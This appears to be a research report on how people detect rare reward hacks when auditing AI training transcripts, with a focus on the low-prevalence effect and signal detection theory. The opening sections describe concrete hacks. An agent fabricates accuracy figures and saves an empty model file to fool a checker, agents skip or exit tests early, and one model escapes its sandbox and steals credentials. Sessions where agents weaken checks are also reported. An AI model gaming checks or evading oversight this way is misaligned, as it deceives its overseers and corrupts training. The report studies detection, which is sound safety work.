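# Human audits for rare reward hacks: the effects of low prevalence and long review sessions

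## What a reward-hack audit is and how detection is measured

A reward hack is an output that earns a high training score in a way the designers did not intend, such as by tampering with a test instead of solving the task. AI developers look for reward hacks partly through audits, in which a person reviews a sample of a model's training outputs and tries to find the hacks that the automatic scoring missed. These audits are error-prone because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and because detection can also fall as a session goes on. Researchers have studied both problems in laboratory search tasks, airport screening, radiology, factory inspection and data labelling. No published experiment appears to have varied how often reward hacks occur and counted how many of them human reviewers miss, so any figure for reward-hack audits is an inference from other tasks.

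### How a hack gets past the verifier

The scoring happens during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a verifier scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The verifier is automatic and can be a set of software tests, some other program, or a second model acting as judge. It measures a stand-in for what the designers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives examples such as user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and passing tests standing in for working code.

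*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a clear case of the gap between passing a check and doing the task. An agent (a model that can run commands and edit files), in this case a run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to build a small machine-learning pipeline that would prepare and split the data, select features, and train and evaluate a classifier. The submission checker looked for a report with three accuracy figures and a file, model.pkl, meant to hold the trained classifier. The agent read the checker's code and worked out that the checker never loaded the file. It then wrote plausible, made-up accuracy figures in the report and saved an empty model.pkl. The submission passed every automated check, and only a recomputation on hidden data, which the benchmark adds to catch such cases, exposed the hack.

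That checker worked correctly. It tested whether a file existed, and the file did. Honest and hacked runs get the same result from such a checker, so the score can't be used to distinguish them.

The same thing happens in real training runs. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, describe two hacks that spread to nearly every training environment of a frontier OpenAI model. In one, the agent exploited a bug to exit before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an exception that made the testing framework skip the tests. If uncorrected, reward hacking may lead to worse behavior. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. The model learned to hack them, and in simulated security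 evaluations it later broke out of its sandbox and stole credentials to get an answer key.

Not every wrong solution that passes a verifier is clearly a hack. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from a coding model's training data and reports that 19.4% passed their tests with a patch that behaves differently from the real fix on a case the task describes. Some of these are presumably honest mistakes that thin tests failed to catch, so a reviewer has to decide where to draw the line between mistakes and hacks.

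### What the reviewer does

Auditors usually review a transcript, which contains the model's commands, the files it read and changed, the outputs it saw, its final answer, and often its written reasoning. The final answer alone is seldom enough. In the runs that *BenchShield* (2026) analyses, agents did legitimate work first and hacked in the middle, so checking the starting state and the final answer would not have caught them. The hack can also be a tiny part of the transcript. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) assembled 169 transcripts of AI agents doing research, all containing hacks, most of which the researchers had planted. In the median transcript, 0.6% of the commands were hacking commands, or three in a run of five hundred.

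The reviewer judges more than whether a transcript contains a hack. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers independently recorded whether each transcript was realistic, whether it contained a hack, what type of hack it was and how hard it was to detect. On a larger scale, staff and contractors at the independent evaluator METR reviewed 2,690 agent runs for *MALT* (2025), a collection of labelled transcripts. In one run they labelled as a hack, the agent was asked to make a fine-tuning script faster, but it skipped the training and linked to the original model as if it were the result.

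At a large developer, people read only a small fraction of a model's output. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document that accompanies a new model) describes an automated review of summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. Researchers reviewed summaries along with underlying transcripts. Various Claude models read roughly 400 transcripts in full, and a human examined the noteworthy claims directly. In this kind of audit, what the person at the end sees depends on every earlier filter.

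### How rare reward hacks are

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a target, here a reward hack. Published rates of reward hacking and related behaviour range from about 0.1% to 80%.

| Setting | What the rate counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of Claude Opus 4.8 | Speculation about satisfying the grader against the task's intent | About 0.1% of episodes | Anthropic, May 2026 system card |
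| SWE-chat, a public set of real coding sessions | Severe "monitor evasion": the agent weakens a review or check without permission | 1.9% of sessions | Transluce (August 2026), cited by Rogero |
| Benchmark with honest solutions available, 13 models | Runs with at least one exploit | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model | Thaman |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark | Retrieving a known solution instead of deriving one | 63% of successful resolutions | Cursor (June 2026), cited by Rogero |
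| Agent benchmark runs | Runs containing reward hacking | 69% (314 of 456) | *BenchShield* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark | Attempts to reward hack | About 80% of attempts | METR (2026), cited by Rogero |

These figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's 0.1% counts speculation in the model's reasoning, and some of those episodes may contain no hack. Cursor's 63% excludes failed runs. Monitor evasion in someone's working session is related to reward hacking, but no training score is at stake. Collections of labelled transcripts are no better a guide to prevalence. METR warns that the frequency of positive labels in its collection is not a meaningful base rate, partly because of how its staff chose which runs to review.

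Even so, the spread in rates is too wide for definitions to explain fully, and the setting accounts for much of it. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks showed more on harder variants, and the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* rarely hacked when told not to. Newer models may push the rate down further. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

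Prevalence also changes within a single training run. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment with production coding environments, the model hacked in under 1% of episodes at the start, and the researchers dated the onset of hacking to when the rate passed 2%. After that, reinforcement can make a successful hack much more common. Baker and colleagues note that very widespread hacks turn up even in a small sample, and their researchers spotted the early-exit hack at the same time as the automated monitor did.

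This report therefore focuses on the hard case, where hacks occur at rates from around 2% down to 0.1% or less. These include hacks that have not yet spread and hacks that work on only a few tasks. At the rate in *BenchShield*, a reviewer who reads 100 transcripts would encounter about 69 hacks. At 0.1%, the reviewer would encounter an average of one hack per 1,000 transcripts.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

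A reviewer scores a hit by flagging an item that contains a hack and a miss by leaving it unflagged. The hit rate, H, is the share of hack-containing items that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate is 1 − H. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of clean items that the reviewer flags. H and F need to be interpreted together. At a prevalence of 1%, a reviewer who flags nothing is right on 99% of the items and raises no false alarms, but has a hit rate of zero.

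The denominators are easy to mix up. Thaman checked an automated classifier by hand on 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, found that 3 of the flagged runs were clean, and reports a false-positive rate of 6%, which is the share of flagged runs that were clean. The false alarm rate F, as used here, is the share of clean items that are flagged, and it could be far lower. If those 50 flags had come from 1,000 runs and the classifier had missed no hacks, F would be 3 out of 953, or 0.3%.

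Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, turns H and F into two numbers, one for the reviewer's ability to tell hacks from clean items and one for their caution in flagging. In this model, each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence for a hack. The evidence from clean items follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from items with hacks follows the same curve shifted up by d′. The reviewer flags any item whose evidence exceeds a cutoff, k.

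To recover d′ and the cutoff from the observed rates one needs the function z, which converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve below it. So z(50%) = 0, z(93.3%) = 1.5 and z(6.7%) = −1.5. Since F is the part of the clean curve above the cutoff, k = −z(F). Since H is the part of the hack curve above the cutoff, z(H) = d′ − k. Putting the two together gives

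d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The number d′ is discriminability, or how well the reviewer tells hacks from clean items whatever the readiness to flag. (Many authors say "sensitivity", but in medicine that word means the hit rate.) The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two curves, k − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means a conservative reviewer, who wants more evidence before flagging and so produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

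A reviewer with H = 93.3% and F = 6.7% has d′ = 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3 and c = −½(1.5 − 1.5) = 0, so this reviewer discriminates well and has no bias toward flagging or passing work. If the reviewer becomes more cautious about flagging, so that c rises to 1 while d′ stays at 3, the hit rate drops to 69.1% and the false alarm rate to 0.6%. If the reviewer instead gets worse at telling hacks from honest work, so that d′ falls to 2 while c stays at 0, the hit rate drops to 84.1% but the false alarm rate rises to 15.9%. Misses increase in both cases, and only the change in false alarms distinguishes them. The remedies differ, because a reviewer who can still tell hacks from honest work may need only a reason to flag more readily. The best criterion at a given prevalence depends on how harmful each type of error is.

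The same arithmetic applies to automated monitors. METR reports that the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs in its reviewed transcripts with F fixed at 5%, which corresponds to a d′ between 2.5 and 2.9. Suppose a developer ran such a monitor over training output in which 0.1% of transcripts contained a hack, and people reviewed only the flagged ones. They would have about one-twentieth as many transcripts to read, but hacks would still be rare, appearing in only 1.6% to 1.8% of them. Real hacks could also be harder to catch than METR's examples, many of which came from models instructed to misbehave and were often obvious.

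Signal detection theory describes transcript review less well than it describes the detection of a brief flash or tone, because a reviewer takes in the evidence gradually and may stop reading before reaching the hack. The hit rate therefore depends on the reviewer's quitting threshold (how long or how thoroughly they search one item before calling it clean) as well as on d′ and c.

A more basic problem is that an ordinary audit leaves no record of its misses, so H can't be computed unless someone knows where all the hacks were. Baker and colleagues could score their monitors on the early-exit and test-skipping hacks because a simple text search found those hacks in hindsight, but they note that such ground truth is generally hard to get. Rarity also makes estimates of H imprecise. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a reviewer must read about 10,000 transcripts to encounter ten hacks. If the reviewer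 catches seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

### Rarity and time on task

The low-prevalence effect is the rise in the miss rate when targets become rare but are otherwise unchanged. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the slowing of responses, as a person spends longer on the task.

An experimenter can measure the low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement separately. For the low-prevalence effect, two groups review the same hacks in sessions of the same length, but hacks appear in half of one group's transcripts and in one in fifty of the other's. For the vigilance decrement, the experimenter keeps prevalence constant, shuffles the order of the transcripts and compares detection at the start and end of the session. Either effect could appear alone, since reviewers might miss a rare hack in the first ten minutes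 or miss common hacks once they are tired. A reviewer several hours into a queue with one hack per thousand transcripts is exposed to both.

The effects of low prevalence and long sessions are easy to confuse in the records of a real audit. A reviewer who starts without knowing the hack rate will learn over the first few hundred transcripts that hacks are very rare, and may grow more reluctant to flag. The reviewer would then catch a smaller share of the hacks as the session went on, as with fatigue, but the cause would be the rarity of hacks, so a rest break would not reverse the decline.

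## Models of why rare targets are missed

A reviewer who becomes more reluctant to flag transcripts after learning that hacks are rare may be behaving sensibly. When almost every transcript is clean, weak signs of a hack are usually misleading, and flagging all of them produces many false alarms for each extra hack caught. Signal detection theory gives the exact amount of reluctance that a given prevalence justifies, which is a useful baseline for judging real reviewers. Psychologists have proposed several ways that real searchers depart from this baseline, such as giving up early or overlooking things that don't resemble the targets they usually find.

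### The best criterion at a given prevalence

Suppose a reviewer has read a transcript and come away with an amount of evidence x. The likelihood ratio, LR(x), is how many times more likely that evidence is to come from a transcript with a hack than from a clean one. If p is the prevalence, the odds that this transcript contains a hack are

p/(1 − p) × LR(x)

The decision to flag also depends on the stakes. Let S_hack be the stakes on a transcript with a hack, meaning the difference in value between catching the hack and missing it. Let S_clean be the stakes on a clean transcript, meaning the difference in value between passing it and flagging it by mistake. Flagging is the better choice when the odds of a hack, multiplied by S_hack, exceed S_clean. In other words, the reviewer should flag when

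LR(x) > β, where β = (1 − p)/p × S_clean/S_hack

For the two bell curves introduced earlier, LR(x) = exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for x puts the best cutoff at k = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′. Since c = k − d′/2, the best criterion is

c = ln(β)/d′

The table applies this rule to a reviewer with a d′ of 3 who treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

| Prevalence | Best c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are real |
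|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 93% | 6.7% | 93% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 78% | 1.3% | 87% |
| 2% | 1.30 | 58% | 0.26% | 82% |
| 1% | 1.53 | 49% | 0.12% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 21% | 0.007% | 75% |

If all errors count the same, the ideal reviewer misses about half the hacks at a prevalence of 1%. Among 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them with hacks, this reviewer misses about 51 hacks and makes about 12 false alarms, for a total of 63 errors. Keeping c at 0 would cut the misses to about 7 but increase the false alarms to about 661.

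In an audit, a miss is probably worse than a false alarm, because a missed hack can spread as training reinforces it, while a false alarm only means that somebody has to take a second look at a transcript. If a miss is 99 times as bad, β at 1% prevalence becomes 99 × 1/99 = 1, and the best c returns to 0. The reviewer then catches 93 of the 100 hacks, but someone has to check about 750 flags, of which only about 12% are real. At 0.1% prevalence, the reviewer would have to treat a miss as 999 times as bad to keep the same hit rate, and only 1.4% of flags would be real. A high miss rate can therefore be a rational response to the wrong stakes. Reviewers may well learn the wrong stakes if colleagues complain about their false alarms and nobody ever discovers their misses.

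Because the formula divides ln(β) by d′, rarity justifies a larger shift for a reviewer who is worse at telling hacks from honest work. If the stakes are equal, prevalence is 1% and d′ is 2 instead of 3, the best c is 2.30 and the hit rate is only about 10%. Making hacks easier to recognise therefore improves detection directly and also reduces the caution about flagging that rarity justifies.

If people behaved like this ideal observer, rarer targets would raise c and lower the rates of both hits and false alarms, but leave d′ unchanged. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from visual search experiments and found roughly this pattern. The criterion shifted towards caution by about 1.8 standard deviations (possibly an overestimate, since smaller studies reported larger shifts), with no reliable change in d′. People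 also tend to answer "no target" faster when targets are rare. Explaining this requires a model of the search itself, because the ideal-observer rule has no term for how long a search should last.

### Two thresholds in one search

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed a model in 2010 in which a searcher attends to one item at a time, such as an object in an X-ray of a suitcase, and judges whether it is a target. If the evidence for that item passes an identification threshold, the searcher answers "present" and the search ends. Otherwise the searcher rejects the item and moves on to another. A searcher who reaches the quitting threshold without finding a target answers "absent". In a transcript, the items would be commands and file edits. The reviewer can miss a hack by reading the crucial command and dismissing it, or by stopping before getting to it.

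A run of clean items lowers the quitting threshold and raises the identification threshold. Each correct "absent" answer makes the searcher slightly quicker to give up on the next display, and discovering a miss makes them slow down again. Searchers discover misses often enough to stay thorough when targets are common, but when targets are rare, little interrupts the run of correct "absent" answers and the quitting threshold keeps falling. Wolfe put the case for stopping early more simply to DOTmed News: "If something is really rare, you might as well quit searching." Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suggest that the identification threshold rises because false alarms make up a growing share of the searcher's mistakes, and the searcher corrects for them by demanding more evidence.

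The two-threshold model predicts that rarity reduces hits and false alarms and speeds up "absent" answers. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this by making prevalence rise and fall smoothly over 1,000 trials of a simulated baggage search. According to their abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), the searchers' criterion and the speed of their "absent" answers changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time to find targets did not. A change in criterion alone would not explain the change in speed.

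The best evidence for a lower quitting threshold is that people look at fewer items when targets are rare, since faster answers alone could come from judging each item more quickly. In *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, Peltier and Becker (2017) tracked the eyes of students who searched for a T among L-like shapes in 24-item displays. When the students could search for as long as they liked, they looked at an average of 7.3 items at 10% prevalence, 9.6 at 50% and 12.9 at 90%. Their correct "absent" answers took 5.4, 7.0 and 8.7 seconds respectively, and their hit rates were 44%, 67% and 82%. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment by the same pair, the searcher never looked at the target in 76% of misses at 10% prevalence.

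People can search much less without a fall in d′ because false alarms fall along with hits. Calculated from Peltier and Becker's average hit and false alarm rates, d′ is about 2.1 at 10% prevalence and 1.7 at 50%, even though the students inspected fewer items at 10%. The stable d′ in Caruso and colleagues' pooled results is therefore compatible with a good deal of early quitting. In an audit, a reviewer's d′ and c don't distinguish hacks they dismissed from hacks they never reached, but reading times would help to separate the two. Encouraging a reviewer to flag more readily won't recover a hack in a part of the transcript they didn't read, unless it also makes them read further.

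The quitting threshold also depends on how soon people find targets when they are present. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports experiments that controlled this timing by tracking eye movements and adding targets to displays partway through a search. When people found targets sooner, they also gave up sooner on displays without one. In one condition, their "absent" answers came more than three seconds, or 25%, faster than in a control experiment. A reviewer who mostly finds blatant hacks near the start of transcripts may learn to stop too early to catch subtle ones, even if hacks are fairly common.

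Some researchers doubt that quitting depends on a separate threshold. *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search* argues that people keep a single running tally of evidence as they sample the display, and stop when it reaches either a "present" or an "absent" boundary. The argument is based on experiments that added a conspicuous item that wasn't a target. When that item resembled the ordinary distractors, people answered "absent" faster and missed more targets. When it shared features with the target, they answered "absent" more slowly. If a conspicuous item just made people quit sooner, its resemblance to the target shouldn't matter.

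On the single-tally view, rarity could start the tally closer to the "absent" boundary. That would produce more misses, fewer false alarms and faster "absent" answers, as the two-threshold model also does. It would also slow correct "present" answers, because the tally would start further from the "present" boundary. Results on the speed of these answers conflict. Wolfe and Van Wert found no change in the time taken to find targets, and another experiment, described below, found that people took longer when targets were rare. In Peltier and Becker's data, people took less time when targets were rare (4.1 seconds at 10% prevalence, 4.6 at 50%). Early quitting could explain the shorter times, since people who give up early miss the targets that would have taken them longest to find. Hit times therefore can't distinguish the two models unless experimenters also control how long people search.

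### Guesses, habits and attention

The two-threshold model also assumes that a person who stops without finding a target will answer "absent", but people sometimes guess "present". In *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013), participants could click on the target or, if they hadn't seen it, press a general "present" button. They used the button more when the search was difficult and when targets were common. Peltier and Becker tested guessing by removing some displays after only five eye fixations and asking for an answer. When there was no target, the students said "present" 5.6% of the time at 10% prevalence and 68% at 90% prevalence. They guessed "present" less often after ten fixations, as expected if they were taking into account the items they had already ruled out.

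This weakens one argument for a stricter identification threshold. False alarms fall when targets become rare, but part of that fall may come from people guessing less often. Guessing probably matters less in transcript review, at least where a reviewer must point to the command that makes the transcript a hack.

Another possibility is that people see the target but answer "absent" out of habit. After hundreds of "absent" answers, they may press the usual key before they have finished deciding. Their criterion for judging an item would not have to change. If this response-habit account were right, misses would be unusually fast, people would often realise their mistake at once, and letting them correct their last answer would recover most of the missed targets.

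Wolfe and Van Wert's results at 98% prevalence count against habit as a general explanation. If repetition made answers hasty, the common "present" answers should have become faster, but they didn't. Instead, the rare "absent" answers became much slower. Some of the experiments in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) used rapid streams of images, so people had no search to cut short, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Lyu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that hasty key presses do not explain prevalence errors in general. Habit may still account for some misses, and a reviewer who has to complete a form for each transcript could similarly start clicking "clean" out of habit.

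Rare targets may also be missed because they attract less attention. Searchers look first at items that resemble what they expect to find, which psychologists call guidance. If people hold a weaker mental picture of a rare target, or give it lower priority, its features will guide their attention less well. This could happen because they haven't seen the target recently or because they don't expect to see it. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) set out to separate these two influences in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*.

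The guidance account's distinctive prediction is that people looking for several kinds of target at once will find the rarer kinds more slowly and miss them more often, even if targets as a whole are common. "Absent" answers need not speed up, since overall prevalence hasn't changed, and false alarms need not fall. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports the predicted pattern for hits, with detection improving in steps as a target's prevalence rose. If the same holds for audits, a reviewer who keeps finding skipped tests might overlook a rarer hack, such as a forged results file, even in a queue where hacks as a whole are common.

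Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) offer a related explanation, developed for moving displays, in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. It builds on an older model by Chun and Wolfe. A quick first look across the scene gives each item a level of activation, which is higher if the item stands out or resembles the target. Only items above an activation threshold then receive a closer look. Becker and colleagues propose that this threshold rises when targets are rare, so people examine fewer items. In a still image, the search ends when no unexamined items above the threshold remain, which would produce the quick "absent" answers that other researchers attribute to a lower quitting threshold.

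Moving displays can test the role of quitting because they can remove it from the task. Becker and colleagues had some participants watch letter shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and press a key whenever they saw the target. These participants never had to answer "absent" or end a trial. Other participants searched still displays of the same shapes. If the effect of rarity came from a quitting threshold applied to each trial, it should have been much smaller in the moving version, but it was of similar size in both. Across the two versions, people detected 48.4% of targets when targets appeared in 40% of displays or equivalent stretches of time, and 43.5% when they appeared in 10%. They also took slightly longer to respond to the rarer targets.

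The evidence for the activation threshold itself is less direct. Becker and colleagues did not track eye movements, so they couldn't rule out that people had stopped searching for part of the time. They acknowledge that stricter or hastier judgements of each item could also have caused the extra misses. They prefer the activation account mainly because the earlier eye-tracking work found that people never looked at most of the targets they missed.

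In their second experiment, participants looked for two letters, one in 40% of displays and the other in 10%, and detected 41.4% of the common letters and 36.8% of the rare ones. A single activation threshold for everything on the screen should have affected both letters equally. So either the threshold depends on the target or guidance towards the rare letter is weaker, which makes the activation and guidance accounts hard to tell apart. Either account would be clearly supported if people looked at rare targets less often but recognised the same proportion of the ones they did look at.

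Skimming a transcript resembles this kind of selection. A reviewer may read closely only the commands that look suspicious at first glance, and so leave unread a hack that looks like a routine edit, even after scrolling to the end. The time spent on a transcript is therefore an imperfect measure of how thoroughly someone searched it.

### When rarity widens the category

The models so far explain why people would miss more targets when targets are rare, but rarity can also make people count more things as targets. Levari and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 and called it prevalence-induced concept change. As Lyu and colleagues describe the work, participants judged whether single dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. As the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50% to 6%, participants began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same happened when they judged whether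 faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

The criterion, c, falls instead of rising. Hits and false alarms both increase, mostly on borderline items, and sensitivity, d′, stays roughly the same. The account has no clear implication for response times, although a person who suspects they are missing targets would have little reason to search less.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the contrast with the low-prevalence effect to whether people get feedback. In their account, people know roughly how often they have answered "yes". Without feedback, a person who notices that they now rarely say "yes" may suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate by saying it more. With feedback after every item, the same person sees that targets are rare and that many of their errors are false alarms, so they say "yes" less. When Lyu and colleagues cut the prevalence of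 blue dots from 50% to 10%, participants became more cautious about saying "yes" with feedback and less cautious without it. Experience with feedback carried over in a version with rounded and bumpy shapes, where participants who had already done the task with feedback showed no concept change when the feedback stopped.

The reversal is less consistent in search tasks. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared searches at 80% and 20% prevalence. With feedback, people missed a larger share of targets when they were rare and gave up sooner. Without feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses or on the time spent on empty displays, but it increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and cancer cells in which withholding feedback removed the shift towards caution without producing a reliable shift the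 other way. Withholding feedback thus seems to weaken the low-prevalence effect more reliably than it reverses it.

A reviewer's concept of a reward hack can widen in this way because the line between a hack and an honest mistake is often unclear. As hacks became rarer, a reviewer without feedback might start flagging careless code or thin tests that they would once have accepted. The recorded hack rate could then stay level while the true rate fell. Looser standards would catch more borderline hacks, but they wouldn't help reviewers catch a blatant hack in a part of the transcript that nobody read.

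Many audits probably give reviewers partial feedback. If a colleague checks every flag, the reviewer hears about their false alarms but almost never about their misses. On Lyu and colleagues' explanation, this should make the reviewer more reluctant to flag, since nearly every mistake they learn about is a false alarm.

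## Experiments and work records on how rarity changes detection

Researchers have compared the detection of rare and common targets among student volunteers, mammographers, airport screeners, people inspecting factory goods and players of a phone game. In the best-known comparisons, the miss rate was roughly two and a half to four times as high when targets were rare. The evidence is less clear on how many of the extra misses come from hasty key presses, whether rarity also makes people worse at telling targets from clean items, and how steeply misses rise when prevalence falls below 1%.

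### Volunteers searching for rare objects

Older experiments on vigilance had shown that people miss rare signals. The signals in those experiments were brief, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, so a person could miss one because of a momentary lapse in attention and have no second chance to see it. A suitcase X-ray or a mammogram stays on the screen until the searcher moves on, so it was possible that rarity would do little harm.

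In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested how the rarity of targets affects detection. Their volunteers searched pictures that loosely resembled airport checkpoint X-rays, with no time limit on each one. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. The more correct "no" answers the volunteers gave, the faster they gave the next ones. Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people were giving up in less time than it usually takes to find a target.

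Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these volunteers had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among photographs of toys, clothing, birds and other objects. Half the participants had an extra key that reversed their previous answer. Everyone completed blocks at three levels of prevalence and saw a message before each set of trials saying how common targets would be. Nobody received feedback.

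| Prevalence | Misses without the correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

In the 2% block, the ten people with the key faced 200 targets in total. They missed about 54 at first, then corrected about 34 of those misses. The participants without the key also seemed to notice some of their mistakes, since they slowed down by 161 milliseconds just after missing a rare target, although nothing on the screen told them they were wrong.

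Fleck and Mitroff's data don't support their conclusion that prevalence has no influence on errors when people can correct them. Even after corrections, people missed 10% of rare targets and 4% of common ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but an experiment with ten people per group could easily fail to detect a real effect of that size.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe answered in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. The low-prevalence effect persisted when people searching X-ray images of luggage could correct their errors. In other experiments at 2% and 50% prevalence, the chance to correct errors reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

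The two sides can both be right about their own tasks. Fleck and Mitroff's photographs never overlapped, and people took less than three seconds on average to search up to 18 of them. Someone who glances at a hammer in such a display will probably recognise it, perhaps a moment after pressing "no". Objects in an X-rayed suitcase overlap, often at odd angles, so a searcher can look straight at a weapon without recognising it or stop before reaching it, and a correction key doesn't help with either kind of miss.

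Researchers also disagreed about whether people miss rare targets because they answer too fast. Wolfe and colleagues had penalised volunteers for fast answers, and found that misses stayed fairly high even though people slowed down. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the penalty gave people a second task, watching the clock, and that volunteers may have waited before starting to search. They also doubted that hasty answers could explain errors in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and see fewer than 100 in a day. Hasty answers probably account for a smaller share of misses in a transcript audit than in a three-second search, because a reviewer who has spent ten minutes on a transcript is unlikely to click "clean" before registering what they have just read.

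The correction dispute also shows that we can infer little about the cause of a criterion shift from the shift itself. Without the correction key, false alarms fell from 0.70% at 50% prevalence to 0.06% at 2%. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 3.7 in both blocks, while c rose from 0.6 to 1.4. This pattern fits a pure shift towards caution, in which people demand more evidence before saying "yes". It also fits Fleck and Mitroff's explanation that many of these people had enough evidence to say "yes" but pressed "no" too quickly out of habit, because either behaviour lowers hits and false alarms together.

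When prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, an observer who follows the ideal rule with fixed stakes should raise c by ln(49)/d′, which is 1.04 when d′ is 3.7. These participants raised it by about 0.8, somewhat less than the ideal rule prescribes.

### What the pooled experiments show

A single experiment of this kind yields few rare targets per person, so pooling results is valuable. Caruso and colleagues took 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, people searched at a medium prevalence of 40% to 60% and at a low prevalence of 1% to 30%. The researchers put different tasks on one scale by expressing each change as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread between individuals. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium one, so a negative g for the criterion means that people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare.

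The pooled g for the criterion was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. g is measured in standard deviations rather than in units of c, so if individuals' criteria had a standard deviation of 0.4, a g of −1.80 would be a rise of 0.72 in c. Assuming that individual criteria follow a bell curve, the average searcher at low prevalence was more cautious than about 96% of searchers at medium prevalence.

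The confidence interval describes the average effect, and the results of single experiments vary much more. Caruso and colleagues estimate that 95% of comparable future experiments would give a g between −3.50 and −0.10. The shift should nearly always be towards caution, but it could be tiny in some tasks and almost twice the average in others. The shift in an audit of training outputs could fall anywhere in that range, or outside it, since people didn't read transcripts in any of the pooled experiments.

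For d′, the pooled g was 0.13 (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37), where positive values mean that people discriminated better at medium prevalence. On average, then, rarity had little or no effect on d′, and a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. The range for future experiments is again much wider, from −0.66 to 0.92, so rarity may still affect d′ in particular tasks.

#### The role of feedback

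Criterion shifts were larger in experiments where people were told after each item whether they were right (trial-level feedback) than in experiments without feedback. The difference was about one standard deviation, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the effect of feedback might be very large or close to zero. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 analyses of this type to find what made the effects larger or smaller. Two were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

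Caruso and colleagues predicted the result in advance, and more direct comparisons agree with it. Both are better reasons to believe it than that p-value. Wolfe's group ran two series of baggage experiments, from 2007 and 2009, with very similar methods, but only the earlier series gave trial-level feedback, and it found more cautious criteria and more misses. In a face-matching task, Papesh and colleagues found a low-prevalence effect only when people received feedback.

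Feedback is not essential, though. Fleck and Mitroff's participants received none, and their miss rate still tripled when they had no correction key. The message before each set of trials had already told them how rare targets were. Feedback may matter mostly because people learn from it that targets are rare, in which case people who already know this would become cautious without it. A reviewer told at the start of an audit that one transcript in a thousand contains a hack could show the effect from the first day.

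There is little evidence on feedback at longer intervals. A summary after each block of trials did not reliably change the criterion, but all six estimates came from one publication. The effect of less frequent feedback matters for audits because a weekly accuracy report is much easier to arrange than a verdict on every transcript.

#### How far to trust the average

Smaller studies found larger criterion shifts. Small studies with weak results may have stayed unpublished, which would make the average too high, or small studies may have used different tasks, in which the shift really is larger. Caruso and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and think missing studies are unlikely to overturn the effect. They could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons they identified, because the original publications didn't report enough data. The direction of the shift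 is probably right, but the estimate of 1.80 is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

The finding about d′ depends on a technical assumption. The usual formula treats the evidence from targets as having the same spread as the evidence from clean items. In many searches some targets are glaring and others barely visible, so their evidence is more spread out. A measure called d_a allows for this:

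d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

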